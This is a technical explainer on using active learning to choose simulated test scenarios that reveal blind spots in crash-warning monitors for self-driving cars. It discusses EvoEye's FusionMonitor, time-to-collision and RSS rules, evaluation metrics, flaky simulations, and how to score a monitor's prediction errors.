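# Active learning for choosing simulated test scenarios that expose blind spots in safety monitors

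## What a safety monitor does and how it fails

A safety monitor is a component that observes a running system and warns when it predicts a safety failure. In a self-driving car, it works alongside the driving system, the software that steers and brakes, and its warning lets a person or a back-up function step in. A monitor can be wrong. In *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes on the theory of monitoring, Bollig (2026) stresses that a monitor usually sees only part of what a system does, and only what has already happened.

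Simulation lets developers look for a monitor's failures without crashing real cars. There are far more situations than they can simulate, so they have to choose which to run. One way is active learning, in which developers use the monitor's errors so far to pick the next situations to simulate, then retrain the monitor on the new simulations.

### A car cuts in

A safety monitor should warn of a crash while braking or steering can still help. For example, a slower car on a highway might move from the next lane into the gap ahead of a self-driving car, whose driving system then brakes too late. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) simulated a case like this in *EvoEye*, using Baidu's driving system, Apollo. Their monitor warned about four seconds before the collision, but an earlier version with less training gave no warning.

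Each run, meaning one simulated execution of a situation, ends in one of four ways:

| | Timely warning | No warning, or a late one |
|---|---|---|
| **Crash** | Correct warning (true positive) | Missed failure (false negative) |
| **No crash** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct silence (true negative) |

The car crashed in both versions of the cut-in, so the driving system failed twice, but the monitor failed only once. A crash reveals a fault in the monitor only if the warning was missing or late. Most automated testing of driving systems searches for crashes, but Cheng and colleagues point out that a crash the monitor already predicts may add little when they retrain it. A search for crashes also does not target false alarms, which happen in runs where nothing goes wrong.

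Testers differ on what counts as a late alarm. Cheng and colleagues treat a frame, one time step of a run, as unsafe if a collision follows within three seconds. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) gave credit only for alarms in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. A warning six seconds before a crash is correct by their rule but a false alarm by the three-second rule. This difference alone means that scores from the two studies are not comparable.

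The two kinds of error also have different consequences. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) describes missed failures as a loss of safety and needless warnings as a loss of availability, the system's ability to do its job. A monitor that warned all the time would miss no failures but would make the car unusable.

### Kinds of monitor

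The simplest monitors apply a formula to the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. One such measure is time-to-collision, the time left before two vehicles hit if both keep their present paths and speeds. *HERMES* (2026), a study of near-misses at traffic lights, credits it to Hayward in 1972. For one car behind another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. If the self-driving car travels at 30 metres per second, the car that cut in travels at 20, and the gap is 25 metres, the time-to-collision is 25 / (30 − 20) = 2.5 seconds. The monitor warns when the time-to-collision drops below a cutoff.

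Time-to-collision can warn of a cut-in too late. *hia-gat* (2026), a study of conflict risk on freeways, computes it only for a follower and a leader in the same lane. Under that definition, it is undefined until the other car has moved over, and by then much of the time for a warning may have passed.

Safe-distance rules allow for braking that has not happened yet. The best known are the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed at the company Mobileye. Their smallest safe gap behind another car is

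$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, and $a$ is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most $b_{\max}$. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third gives its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

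With the same speeds as before, a response time of one second, a possible acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking rates of 5 and 8 m/s², the safe gap is about 108 metres. At a gap of 60 metres, time-to-collision is a comfortable six seconds, but the gap is unsafe under RSS because the front car might brake hard.

RSS also has a sideways safe distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation counts as dangerous only when the cars violate both distances. This condition prevents every car in the next lane from setting off the monitor, but it also means that a cut-in triggers no alarm until the cars violate the sideways distance.

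The parameters also involve a trade-off. A higher $b_{\max}$ covers more emergencies but requires larger gaps, and at the extreme the self-driving car must treat every car ahead as stationary. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that using RSS as a safety check also depends on accurate measurements. If the driving system misjudges where the other car is, a monitor that relies on the same perception repeats the mistake.

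Anomaly detectors measure how unusual the current input is, without using rules about traffic. Stocco and colleagues built SelfOracle, a monitor that uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. They trained it on camera images from ordinary driving, so it rebuilds familiar scenes well and strange ones badly. They then fitted a probability distribution to the rebuilding errors from ordinary driving and set the warning threshold so that only a chosen share of those errors, such as 5%, would exceed it. In use, SelfOracle averages the error over several frames so that one odd image does not trigger a warning.

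SelfOracle detects unusual images, so it is well suited to the darkness, rain, snow and fog that were added to a simulator to test it. Another car cutting in on a clear day is harder for it to detect, because each image may look ordinary until the crash.

Other monitors learn from examples of failure, using signals from inside the driving system. The EvoEye monitor takes as input the detected vehicles, their predicted paths, and the driving system's planned path and control commands. It computes a risk score between 0 and 1 and warns when the score reaches a threshold. In principle, such a monitor can detect early that a vehicle is about to cut in, because the vehicle's predicted path crosses the planned one.

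In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether a monitor needs access to a driving system's internal activations. They used VAD, a neural network that plans a car's path, and trained monitors to predict when the planned path would stray more than two metres, on average, from a human expert's. A monitor trained on VAD's activations scored 0.868, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor that received only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the activations brought no clear gain.

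The comparison somewhat favours the simpler monitor, because the error is a property of the planned path. On plans that would pass within a metre of another road user, which is closer to the cut-in problem, both monitors scored only about 0.70. These results don't count against EvoEye's choice of signals, because planned paths and detected vehicles are outputs of the driving system's modules, much closer to what the simpler monitor used than to raw activations.

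### Measuring how often a monitor is wrong

The usual measures all come from counts of the four outcomes. Stocco and colleagues report these counts, in three-second windows, for one version of SelfOracle, which monitored a steering network called DAVE-2 in unfamiliar weather and light.

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure followed** | 149 | 47 |
| **No failure followed** | 304 | 1,970 |

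- Recall is the share of failures that the monitor warned of: 149 / (149 + 47) = 76.0%.
- Precision is the share of warnings that were right: 149 / (149 + 304) = 32.9%.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe windows that drew a warning: 304 / (304 + 1,970) = 13.4%.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.459. It is low whenever either of them is low.

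Accuracy would be a misleading measure here, because a monitor that never warned would have classified 92% of these windows correctly, compared with 86% for SelfOracle.

The researchers set the threshold for a false positive rate of 5% in ordinary driving, where the measured rate was 4.2%. In the unfamiliar conditions, the rate was about three times as high. A stricter threshold lowered it to 5.8% but also reduced recall from 76.0% to 54.6%.

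Even a rate that sounds low can produce mostly false alarms, because safe frames vastly outnumber unsafe ones. In the highway test of Cheng and colleagues, 1,475 of 55,147 frames were unsafe, or 2.7%. They aimed for a false positive rate of 5%, and 5% of the 53,672 safe frames is about 2,700 false alarms. Their first monitor caught 47% of the unsafe frames, which is about 690 correct warnings. Only one warning in five was right. Perfect recall would have raised that to only about one in three. If half of all frames had been unsafe, the same two rates would have made nine warnings in ten correct. (A driver would notice fewer than 2,700 alarms, since neighbouring frames often belong to the same one.)

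All these figures depend on the threshold, so researchers also report two measures that cover every threshold. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe frame gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve.

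Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on any dataset. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, show that its AUPRC equals the share of positives, which is about 0.08 for the counts in the table. The SelfOracle version in the table looks excellent by its AUROC of 0.902 but poor by its AUPRC of 0.354.

Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer precision-recall plots when positives are rare, since precision shows what fraction of warnings are correct. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute that rarity makes AUPRC better than AUROC for comparing models. They prove that correcting a ranking mistake between two neighbouring scores improves AUROC equally wherever it occurs, but improves AUPRC more when the scores are high. This is a serious drawback for a safety monitor, because AUPRC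 gives the least weight to the worst missed failures, which are crashes that the monitor scored as very low risk. AUPRC is therefore a poor measure of blind spots, though it is still useful for judging the burden of false alarms.

A monitor can have a good overall AUROC and still be nearly useless in a whole class of situations. Advani and colleagues also predicted when VAD's planned heading would differ from the expert's by more than ten degrees. A predictor that used only the driving command, such as whether to turn, had an AUROC of 0.795, because these errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp turns, every monitor did little better than chance.

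### Choosing what to simulate

To search for situations where the monitor fails, testers describe a situation with numbers they can vary. When another car cuts in, these might be the speeds of both cars, the gap between them and the moment the other car moves over. One setting of the numbers is a scenario, and all the settings the tester allows make up the scenario space. A blind spot is a region of that space where the monitor is often wrong, such as slow cars cutting in late.

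Uniform sampling draws scenarios with equal probability from every part of the space. It needs no theory of where the monitor is weak, but most of its runs test scenarios that the monitor already handles well. If a blind spot fills 1% of the space, a hundred uniform runs will land in it once on average, and the probability that they all miss it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Targeted sampling draws more scenarios from places where earlier results suggest the monitor will be wrong.

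Targeted sampling is a form of active learning, which uses the learner's current weaknesses to choose which data to collect next. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes the usual version, in which a model trains on a few labelled examples and then selects for labelling the new examples expected to improve it most. This is useful when labels are hard to obtain. *Prediction of Runtime Parameters of Parallel Chemistry Applications* (2026) applies it to chemistry programs for which each label requires a trial run on a supercomputer. Each label for a safety monitor likewise requires a full simulated drive.

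The search for blind spots differs from textbook active learning in two ways. First, a textbook learner often picks from existing examples, whereas a scenario sampler makes up new ones. Second, the simulator labels each scenario by whether the car crashed. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) notes that made-up examples can be meaningless to the people who have to label them, a problem that simulator labels largely avoid.

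The other difference concerns what to aim at. A common rule in active learning is to pick the examples about which the model is least certain. But a monitor can be certain and wrong, as when it gives a risk score near zero just before a crash, and a search for uncertainty would pass over that scenario. Aiming at error avoids this, at a price: nobody knows the error until the simulation has run. The sampler has to guess from the errors in earlier runs, which leads to a loop:

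1. Choose scenarios, using the errors from earlier runs as a guide.
2. Simulate them, and record both the monitor's predictions and what happened.
3. Score each run by how far the predictions were from what happened.
4. Retrain the monitor on the runs collected so far, and return to step 1.

One pass through the loop is a round. Uniform sampling uses the same loop but doesn't use the scores from step 3 in step 1, so a fair test of targeted sampling changes only that step and keeps the number of runs the same. The guess in step 1 works only if similar scenarios tend to produce similar errors, and it needs a first error to start from. Until a run lands in or near a blind spot, the scores contain no sign of it, so a targeted sampler still has to use some of its runs on scenarios from across the whole space.

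## Defining the scenarios, the labels and the first monitor

Before the first round of active learning, developers have to define the scenario space and the labels, and train a first monitor. The search can find the monitor's errors only in situations that the scenario space includes, and the labels determine what counts as an error.

Cheng and colleagues made these choices for EvoEye, the system behind the cut-in example. They connected Apollo to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Apollo detected the other vehicles from raw sensor data generated by CARLA, so the runs include Apollo's perception errors. Some earlier studies gave Apollo the vehicles' true positions, which kept these errors out of the data.

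### Choosing the scenario space

EvoEye has two scenario spaces, a highway and a four-way intersection, both derived from a US government list of common pre-crash situations. On the highway, six other vehicles follow, overtake, cut in and brake suddenly. Twenty parameters set their positions, speeds, cut-in triggers and braking. At the intersection, the self-driving car goes straight while five other vehicles turn across its path, cross from the side or merge. Ten parameters set their speeds and start times.

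Even the smaller space is too large to test in full. If every parameter had only two settings, the intersection would have 1,024 scenarios and the highway more than a million. Cheng and colleagues began with 177 training runs for the intersection and 107 for the highway.

Each extra parameter makes the space harder to search, but the search can't find a hazard that no parameter controls. The intersection parameters control only the timing and speed of five vehicles, so no sampler could use them to find a blind spot for cyclists or heavy rain. The limits on each parameter can also exclude hazards. In a highway test in *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), the top speed of the surrounding vehicles varies from 15 to 20 metres per second, which excludes a tractor that can't go faster than 10.

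Some relevant factors are hard to guess in advance. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, placed 14 objects at the roadside in CARLA. Each stuck out half a metre into the lane and left about eight metres free. A driving system called TFv6 passed twelve of the objects cleanly in every run, but it would not drive past the vending machine or the plastic chair in two runs out of three for each. A tester who varied only how far the object stuck out would probably have missed this. This fault was in the driving system, but a monitor could have a similar gap.

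*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) notes that the industry's SOTIF safety standard sets the goal of testing all relevant scenarios, and that adequate coverage remains a major challenge. Developers can list hazards using experts or recorded traffic, but they can't establish from either source that the list is complete.

A scenario space can also contain things that could not happen on a road. Bulat and colleagues tried 23 objects as obstacles. Two failed geometry checks, and another seven passed but then tipped over, rolled, sank or fell through the road once the simulator applied physics. In a test with oncoming traffic, cars that entered 0.45 seconds apart hit each other before the self-driving car arrived.

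To catch such defects, the researchers let each object settle in the simulator, rejected it if it ended up more than ten millimetres from its intended position, and checked recordings of the traffic. A search for monitor errors needs similar checks, because a monitor may well be wrong about a scene in which a vending machine falls through the road, and the sampler would then select more scenes like it.

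Other crashes are physically possible but unavoidable. Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, argue that a valid test scenario should carry a high risk of collision, but that a competent driver should be able to avoid it and the other vehicles should move as human drivers would. They define a value for each traffic state $s$:

$$V^*(s) = \min_{\pi} \max_{t}\, h(s_t)$$

$h$ is negative while the two vehicles are a safe distance apart and positive when they are not, and $\pi$ is a way of driving the self-driving car. If $V^*(s)$ is zero or less, at least one way of driving avoids a collision. Cui and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate $V^*(s)$ from 300,000 simulated interactions. At each step, their generator takes the 20 moves that a model of human driving rates most likely for the other vehicle. It then picks the one that brings the vehicles closest together while leaving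 a collision avoidable.

Whether to exclude unavoidable crashes from a monitor's scenario space depends on what the warning is for. An unavoidable crash is of little use as a test if the warning triggers braking or steering, but it is a useful test if the warning tightens the seat belts, because passengers need that protection when a crash can't be avoided. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many of their crashes a better driver could have avoided.

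### Labelling the frames

The EvoEye label depends only on the time left before a collision. If the first collision happens at time $\tau_{\text{col}}$, the label of the frame at time $\tau_t$ is

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (unsafe)} & \text{if } 0 < \tau_{\text{col}} - \tau_t \le H \\ 0 \text{ (safe)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The horizon $H$ is three seconds, and a run stops when the car crashes. Every crash therefore contributes 59 unsafe frames, at about 20 frames per second, whether the danger was visible early or late.

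Cheng and colleagues took the three seconds from research on seat belts that tighten before a crash, which considered warnings of 0.5 to 3 seconds. They acknowledge that three seconds may not be enough time to prevent a crash. A car at 30 metres per second covers 90 metres in that time. With a one-second response and braking at 8 m/s², it needs about 86 metres to stop, so it could just avoid a stationary obstacle. On a wet road that allowed only 5 m/s², it would need 120 metres.

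A one-second horizon would make prediction easier, because a crash that close is usually visible, but the warning would often come too late to prevent it. It would also reduce the share of highway test frames labeled unsafe from 2.7% to about 0.9%. A five-second horizon would raise the share to about 4.5%, but many of the added frames would come from before the other driver had started to move over. Those frames look like ordinary driving, so a monitor can't reliably predict a crash from them.

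The cutoff also produces some odd results. The first second of the retrained monitor's useful warning in the cut-in example counts as a false alarm. Near misses are labelled safe throughout, even if the cars pass ten centimetres apart, so a warning about one doesn't count as correct.

### The starting data

Cheng and colleagues drew all the initial runs at random from the two scenario spaces.

| | Runs | Runs with a crash | Frames | Unsafe frames |
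|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Highway, training** | 107 | 33 (30.8%) | 63,191 | 1,947 (3.1%) |
| **Highway, test** | 100 | 25 (25.0%) | 55,147 | 1,475 (2.7%) |
| **Intersection, training** | 177 | 110 (62.1%) | 54,094 | 6,490 (12.0%) |
| **Intersection, test** | 177 | 92 (52.0%) | 62,382 | 5,428 (8.7%) |

The crash shares are high because the scenario spaces were designed to be dangerous, so they don't indicate how often Apollo would crash on a real road. The frame counts also overstate how much data there is, because the 1,475 unsafe frames in the highway test come from only 25 crashes and neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

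For the same reason, developers should put all the frames from a run in the same set, either training or test. If one frame went into the training set and the next into the test set, the monitor could score well by recognising a scene it had trained on. Cheng and colleagues kept the runs separate. Developers who simulate a scenario several times should also keep all its runs in the same set.

### How FusionMonitor works

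EvoEye's monitor is a small neural network called FusionMonitor. It reads the messages that Apollo's modules send one another and processes each frame in four steps:

1. **Encode each module's output.** The perception module supplies the position, heading and speed of each detected vehicle, and the prediction module supplies each vehicle's expected path. A small network processes the vehicles one by one, and a weighted average then combines them, so their number can vary. Two more networks process the planned path and the steering, throttle and brake commands.
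2. **Fuse the modules.** Another network turns the four results into a single summary of the frame.
3. **Add memory.** The monitor combines the summaries of the last ten frames, about half a second, to capture how the situation is changing. At the start of a run, it fills the gaps with copies of the first frame.
4. **Compute the risk.** A final layer turns the result into the risk score.

Training adjusts the network to reduce its binary cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. The penalty is $-\ln s$ for an unsafe frame with risk score $s$ and $-\ln(1-s)$ for a safe one. For example, an unsafe frame has a penalty of 0.11 if its score is 0.9 and 2.30 if its score is 0.1.

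FusionMonitor has only about 35,000 parameters. It takes 6.26 milliseconds per frame on a CPU, well within Apollo's control cycle of 50 to 100 milliseconds. It takes longer on a GPU, 10.6 milliseconds, because starting the computation takes longer than the computation itself.

Cheng and colleagues chose the ten-frame memory after comparing it with memories of 1, 5 and 20 frames. Their ten-frame scores in that comparison are identical to FusionMonitor's test results, so they seem to have used the test set to make the choice. This mild leakage probably inflates the monitor's scores a little, especially on the highway, where a 20-frame memory lowered the AUPRC from 0.208 to 0.159.

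### Setting the warning threshold

Cheng and colleagues used only runs without a crash to set thresholds for false positive rates of 0.05 and 0.01. As with SelfOracle, only that share of safe frames should exceed the threshold. With 40,000 frames, the threshold would be roughly the 2,000th or 400th highest score. They adjusted the time-to-collision cutoff, the RSS margins and SelfOracle's threshold to the same false positive rates, so that no monitor could catch more crashes simply by warning more often.

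They don't specify which safe runs they used to set the threshold, and the choice matters. A monitor tends to give low scores to safe runs it trained on, so a threshold set on those runs would be too low and would cause extra false alarms on new ones. A threshold set on the test runs would meet the false-alarm target almost automatically, an advantage no monitor has on the road. The cleanest solution is to set thresholds on a third set of runs used for nothing else.

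The target false positive rate was 5%. Estimated from the reported precision and recall, FusionMonitor's rate on the test set was about 5.0% on the highway and 5.6% at the intersection, compared with 4.6% and 4.4% for RSS. Some of the excess may come from the safe frames in crash runs, where danger is already building up more than three seconds before the collision. The difference in rates slightly favours FusionMonitor in the comparison with RSS, but not enough to change the result.

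### How well the first monitor works

Before any further rounds, FusionMonitor caught more unsafe frames than the other three monitors in both spaces. The figures for the learned monitors are averages over three training runs.

| | Recall at 5% | Recall at 1% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highway** | | | |
| Time-to-collision | 23.1% | 0.0% | 0.711 |
| RSS | 31.8% | 10.8% | 0.688 |
| SelfOracle | 30.6% | 8.3% | 0.782 |
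| FusionMonitor | 47.0% | 17.6% | 0.872 |
| **Intersection** | | | |
| Time-to-collision | 21.6% | 1.6% | 0.663 |
| RSS | 26.9% | 10.3% | 0.668 |
| SelfOracle | 52.5% | 23.5% | 0.903 |
| FusionMonitor | 76.3% | 54.3% | 0.965 |

Time-to-collision and RSS were at a disadvantage because FusionMonitor trained on 33 highway crashes and 110 intersection crashes from the same scenario spaces as the test. Those two formulas use no training examples, and SelfOracle trains only on ordinary driving. The results show that examples of failure help a monitor predict similar failures, but not that FusionMonitor would beat RSS in a situation missing from its training data.

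The highway results also vary between training runs, with a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points for the 47.0% recall and 9.0 points for the 17.6% figure.

Combining the modules gave the monitor only a modest advantage over some single-module versions. At the intersection, the full monitor had an AUROC of 0.965, against 0.960 for a version that used only the predicted paths of other vehicles. On the highway, the full monitor had an AUROC of 0.872, against 0.786 for that version and 0.842 for one that used only Apollo's planned path.

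The share of crashes preceded by a warning matters more to a passenger. At the 5% setting on the highway, SelfOracle warned at least once in the last three seconds before 97.3% of crashes, and FusionMonitor did so before 81.3%. SelfOracle's figure is only slightly above chance, since a monitor that warned in a random 5% of frames would have a 95% chance of warning at least once in the 59 unsafe frames before a crash.

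Requiring several warnings in a row removes most of this luck. When the rule was ten in a row, which takes half a second, FusionMonitor detected 34.7% of the highway crashes and SelfOracle detected 12.0%. At the intersection, the figures were 72.1% and 44.2%. FusionMonitor's warnings are steadier, but it still gave no sustained warning before about two-thirds of the highway crashes. All the highway percentages are rough because that test had only 25 crashes. The earlier figure of 81.3%, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 92%.

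FusionMonitor also warned earlier. At the 5% setting, with three warnings in a row required, its average lead time was 2.31 seconds on the highway and 2.48 at the intersection, compared with 1.10 and 1.67 for SelfOracle and 1.22 and 1.31 for time-to-collision. These averages leave out the crashes that each monitor missed.

### When the same scenario ends differently

Each of these labels comes from a single run, but the same scenario can end in a crash in one run and safely in the next. Software engineers call such a test flaky. For *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each with the same driving system. The number of safety violations changed between runs in 96 of the scenarios (43.6%). Their earlier paper, *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in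 simulated environments* (2025), put the share of flaky scenarios at over 31%.

One of the flakiest scenarios, a cut-in on a three-lane motorway, had six different outcomes in ten runs. In one, the other car pulled ahead, cut in and caused a severe collision. In another, it stayed slightly behind and the cars collided more gently, so the self-driving car could continue.

The 43.6% overstates the problem for a crash monitor, because it includes changes in other violations, such as driving too slowly. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of Apollo, gives a more direct measure. It collected 658 scenarios that had ended in a collision and ran each of them nine more times. Each round of reruns reproduced 86% to 91% of the collisions, and only 471 scenarios (71.6%) ended in a collision every time.

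Osikowicz and colleagues found that in 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, repeated runs differed within the first three observations, so they think the main cause is how the simulator sets up a scenario. They also suspect rounding errors and parallel tasks that finish in a varying order. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) identifies another cause, which is that CARLA's pedestrians move at random even when the tester fixes the random seed.

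Huai and colleagues used Apollo's built-in simulator and traced the variation to message timing. Apollo's planning module always produces the same path from the same input, but small delays change which messages it has received when it starts to plan. EvoEye combines Apollo with CARLA, so both kinds of variation probably affect it. Cheng and colleagues trained each learned monitor three times, which accounts for chance in training but not in the simulator.

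Researchers can compare FusionMonitor and RSS fairly despite flakiness. A monitor that only watches has no effect on the driving, so they can test every monitor on the same recorded runs. But one run can give a misleading picture of a scenario. In one of Huai and colleagues' examples, Apollo crashed in 4 runs out of 20. A risk score of 0.2 would be about right early in that scenario, before the runs diverge, but it would look far too low in the runs that crash. An error score from a single run therefore depends partly on chance, and a sampler may keep returning to a scenario where there is nothing left to learn. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) found in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that flaky outcomes can also substantially distort searches for failures of the driving system.

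Running a scenario several times gives an estimate of its crash probability rather than a single outcome. If a scenario crashes 20% of the time, one run has an 80% chance of showing no crash, while ten runs have an 89% chance of including at least one. The estimate from ten runs is still rough, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Bulat and colleagues treat each run as a random draw and resample the runs to get an interval around each result, so noise in the simulator widens the interval.

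Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 random scenarios ten times each as a check before the main experiment, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per run. If every scenario in the main experiment were also run ten times, a budget of 100 runs would cover only ten scenarios. For training, it is probably better to use most runs on new scenarios, because results from similar scenarios also show how often a situation ends in a crash. Repeats are more useful in the test set and for the few scenarios with the largest errors, where one lucky or unlucky run could mislead the search.

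Another remedy, which *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes, is to run each scenario in several simulators and prioritize outcomes on which they agree. But this could discard failures that a monitor needs to learn from. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a fast, simplified simulator and a detailed one. The two gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but nearly all of that agreement was on safe runs. They agreed on a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. Keeping only the agreed outcomes from a pair like this would discard most of the failures, though two detailed simulators might agree more often.

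## Scoring a run by the monitor's prediction error

After each run, the sampler needs a number for how wrong the monitor was. EvoEye uses the average gap between the monitor's risk scores and the labels. For a run of scenario $x$ with $n$ frames, the error score is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |s_i - y_i|$$

Here $s_i$ is the risk score for frame $i$, and $y_i$ is its label, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The result is 0 if every prediction was perfect and 1 if every prediction was wrong with full confidence. It doesn't depend on the warning threshold, so a safe frame with a risk score of 0.4 adds the same error whether or not it set off an alarm.

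Cheng and colleagues contrast the monitor's prediction error with measures of how dangerous the traffic was, such as the minimum distance between the self-driving car and other vehicles. That distance is zero in every crash, whether or not the monitor predicted it, and large during a false alarm on an open road.

### A worked example

The published frame counts show a weakness in the error score. The highway training runs average about 590 frames, and each crash contributes about 59 unsafe frames. The table below applies the formula to four hypothetical runs of that length, so its figures are not results from EvoEye. Real crash runs end at the impact, so they may be shorter than average, which would raise their scores.

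| | Minimum distance | Average over all frames | Safe and unsafe frames averaged separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crash, risk score 0 throughout** | 0 m | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| **Safe run, risk score 0.2 throughout** | More than 0 m | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **Crash, risk score jumps from 0 to 1 six seconds before** | 0 m | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| **Crash, risk score jumps from 0 to 1 three seconds before** | 0 m | 0.00 | 0.00 |

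A monitor that misses the crash is wrong in 59 of 590 frames, so the run scores 0.10. The safe run scores twice that, even though it triggers no alarm at any threshold above 0.2. A sampler that followed these scores would search near the safe run before searching near the missed crash. A warning six seconds before the crash would also score as badly as no warning, because its first three seconds fall on frames labelled safe.

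This happens because unsafe frames make up a tenth of the run and so get a tenth of the weight. A missed crash has even less effect on the score in longer runs. Intersection runs average about 306 frames, so the same complete miss would score 0.19 there.

One solution is to average the two kinds of frame separately and then combine the results:

$$f_w(x) = w\,E_{\text{unsafe}} + (1-w)\,E_{\text{safe}}$$

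$E_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $E_{\text{safe}}$ are the average errors on unsafe and safe frames, and $w$ is the weight on the unsafe ones. A safe run has no unsafe frames, so its $E_{\text{unsafe}}$ counts as zero. With $w = 0.5$, the missed crash scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 and the safe run scores (0 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.1, which reverses their order.

A higher weight reflects the view that a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. With $w = 0.8$, the missed crash scores 0.80 and the safe run 0.04. But a very high weight would hide serious false alarms. At 0.8, no safe run could score more than 0.2, even if the alarm sounded from start to finish. A crash that the monitor rated at 0.75 throughout the last three seconds, which is a fairly good prediction, would also score 0.2. Developers could avoid this problem by ranking crash runs and safe runs separately and giving each group a fixed share of the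 simulations.

Another option is to count only false alarms and missed alarms. This would give the safe run in the example a score of zero, as it should. However, a crash that the monitor rated just below the threshold would score the same as one it rated at zero, so the sampler would have no information about which mistakes are largest. Cheng and colleagues don't report testing any of these alternatives, so it is unclear how much using the plain average hurt their results.

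### Error, uncertainty and disagreement

The monitor's prediction error can be measured only after the simulation, but its uncertainty can be computed without knowing the outcome. This uncertainty is highest when the monitor's risk score is near 0.5.

Scoring runs by the monitor's uncertainty saves effort when a prediction takes much less work to obtain than a label. If a monitor reads the system's state directly, developers can compute its uncertainty before they simulate what happens next. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) suggests doing this to choose training data. FusionMonitor, however, reads messages that exist only after Apollo has driven the scenario. By then the simulator has also produced the label, so using uncertainty saves no effort and still misses the monitor's confident mistakes.

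Disagreement among several monitors can reveal some of these mistakes. Developers train the monitors from different random starting points and compare their risk scores for the same frame. If one gives 0.05 and another 0.95, both are confident and at least one is badly wrong. But if the monitors train on the same runs and those runs lack a type of crash, they may all rate it as safe, and comparing their scores won't reveal the mistake.

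Even in familiar situations, disagreement is only a rough guide to error. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) tested it on neural networks that predict how a scene will change. The rank correlation between disagreement and true error, where 1 would be a perfect match, fell from 0.56 at one step ahead to 0.22 at 15 steps ahead. These figures may not apply to FusionMonitor, which makes a single prediction about the next three seconds instead of predicting step by step, but they are a reason to be careful about using disagreement to find missed early warnings.

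A separate model could also learn to predict where errors will occur. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie et al., 2026) does this for driving policies, which are neural networks that learn to drive by trial and error. Its predictor estimates whether the current policy will get through a scenario, based partly on how that policy would react to situations an earlier version encountered there. Of the 10% of cases the predictor rated most likely to fail, 88.5% did. The figure was 76% to 80% for simple rules, such as using the policy's own estimate of how well it would do. A similar predictor might work for a monitor's errors, though a hundred or so runs may be too few to train it.

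For a monitor like FusionMonitor, measured error is the best of these signals for completed runs, because it catches confident mistakes and requires no extra work. However, a large error doesn't always mean there is something to learn.

### Errors that retraining can't remove

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), a study of how learning agents explore, attributes prediction error to too little data, randomness, missing information, a model that is too simple, and training that fails to find a good solution. More data can fix the first of these, but an agent that seeks out its own prediction errors can get stuck on the others. In the paper's example, the agent would keep watching a television showing static forever because the next image is always unpredictable.

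A search for a monitor's errors can get stuck in the same way. If Apollo's perception module fails to detect a crossing car, the car will not appear in any of the messages that FusionMonitor reads, and retraining will not help the monitor predict the crash. Labels also cause errors. Frames taken 3.05 and 2.95 seconds before a crash look almost the same but have opposite labels, so the monitor has to be wrong about at least one of them.

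Flaky scenarios are another source. Suppose that a crash follows a certain kind of frame with probability $p$, and that nothing in the signals shows which runs will crash. The correct risk score is $p$, and its average error is

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

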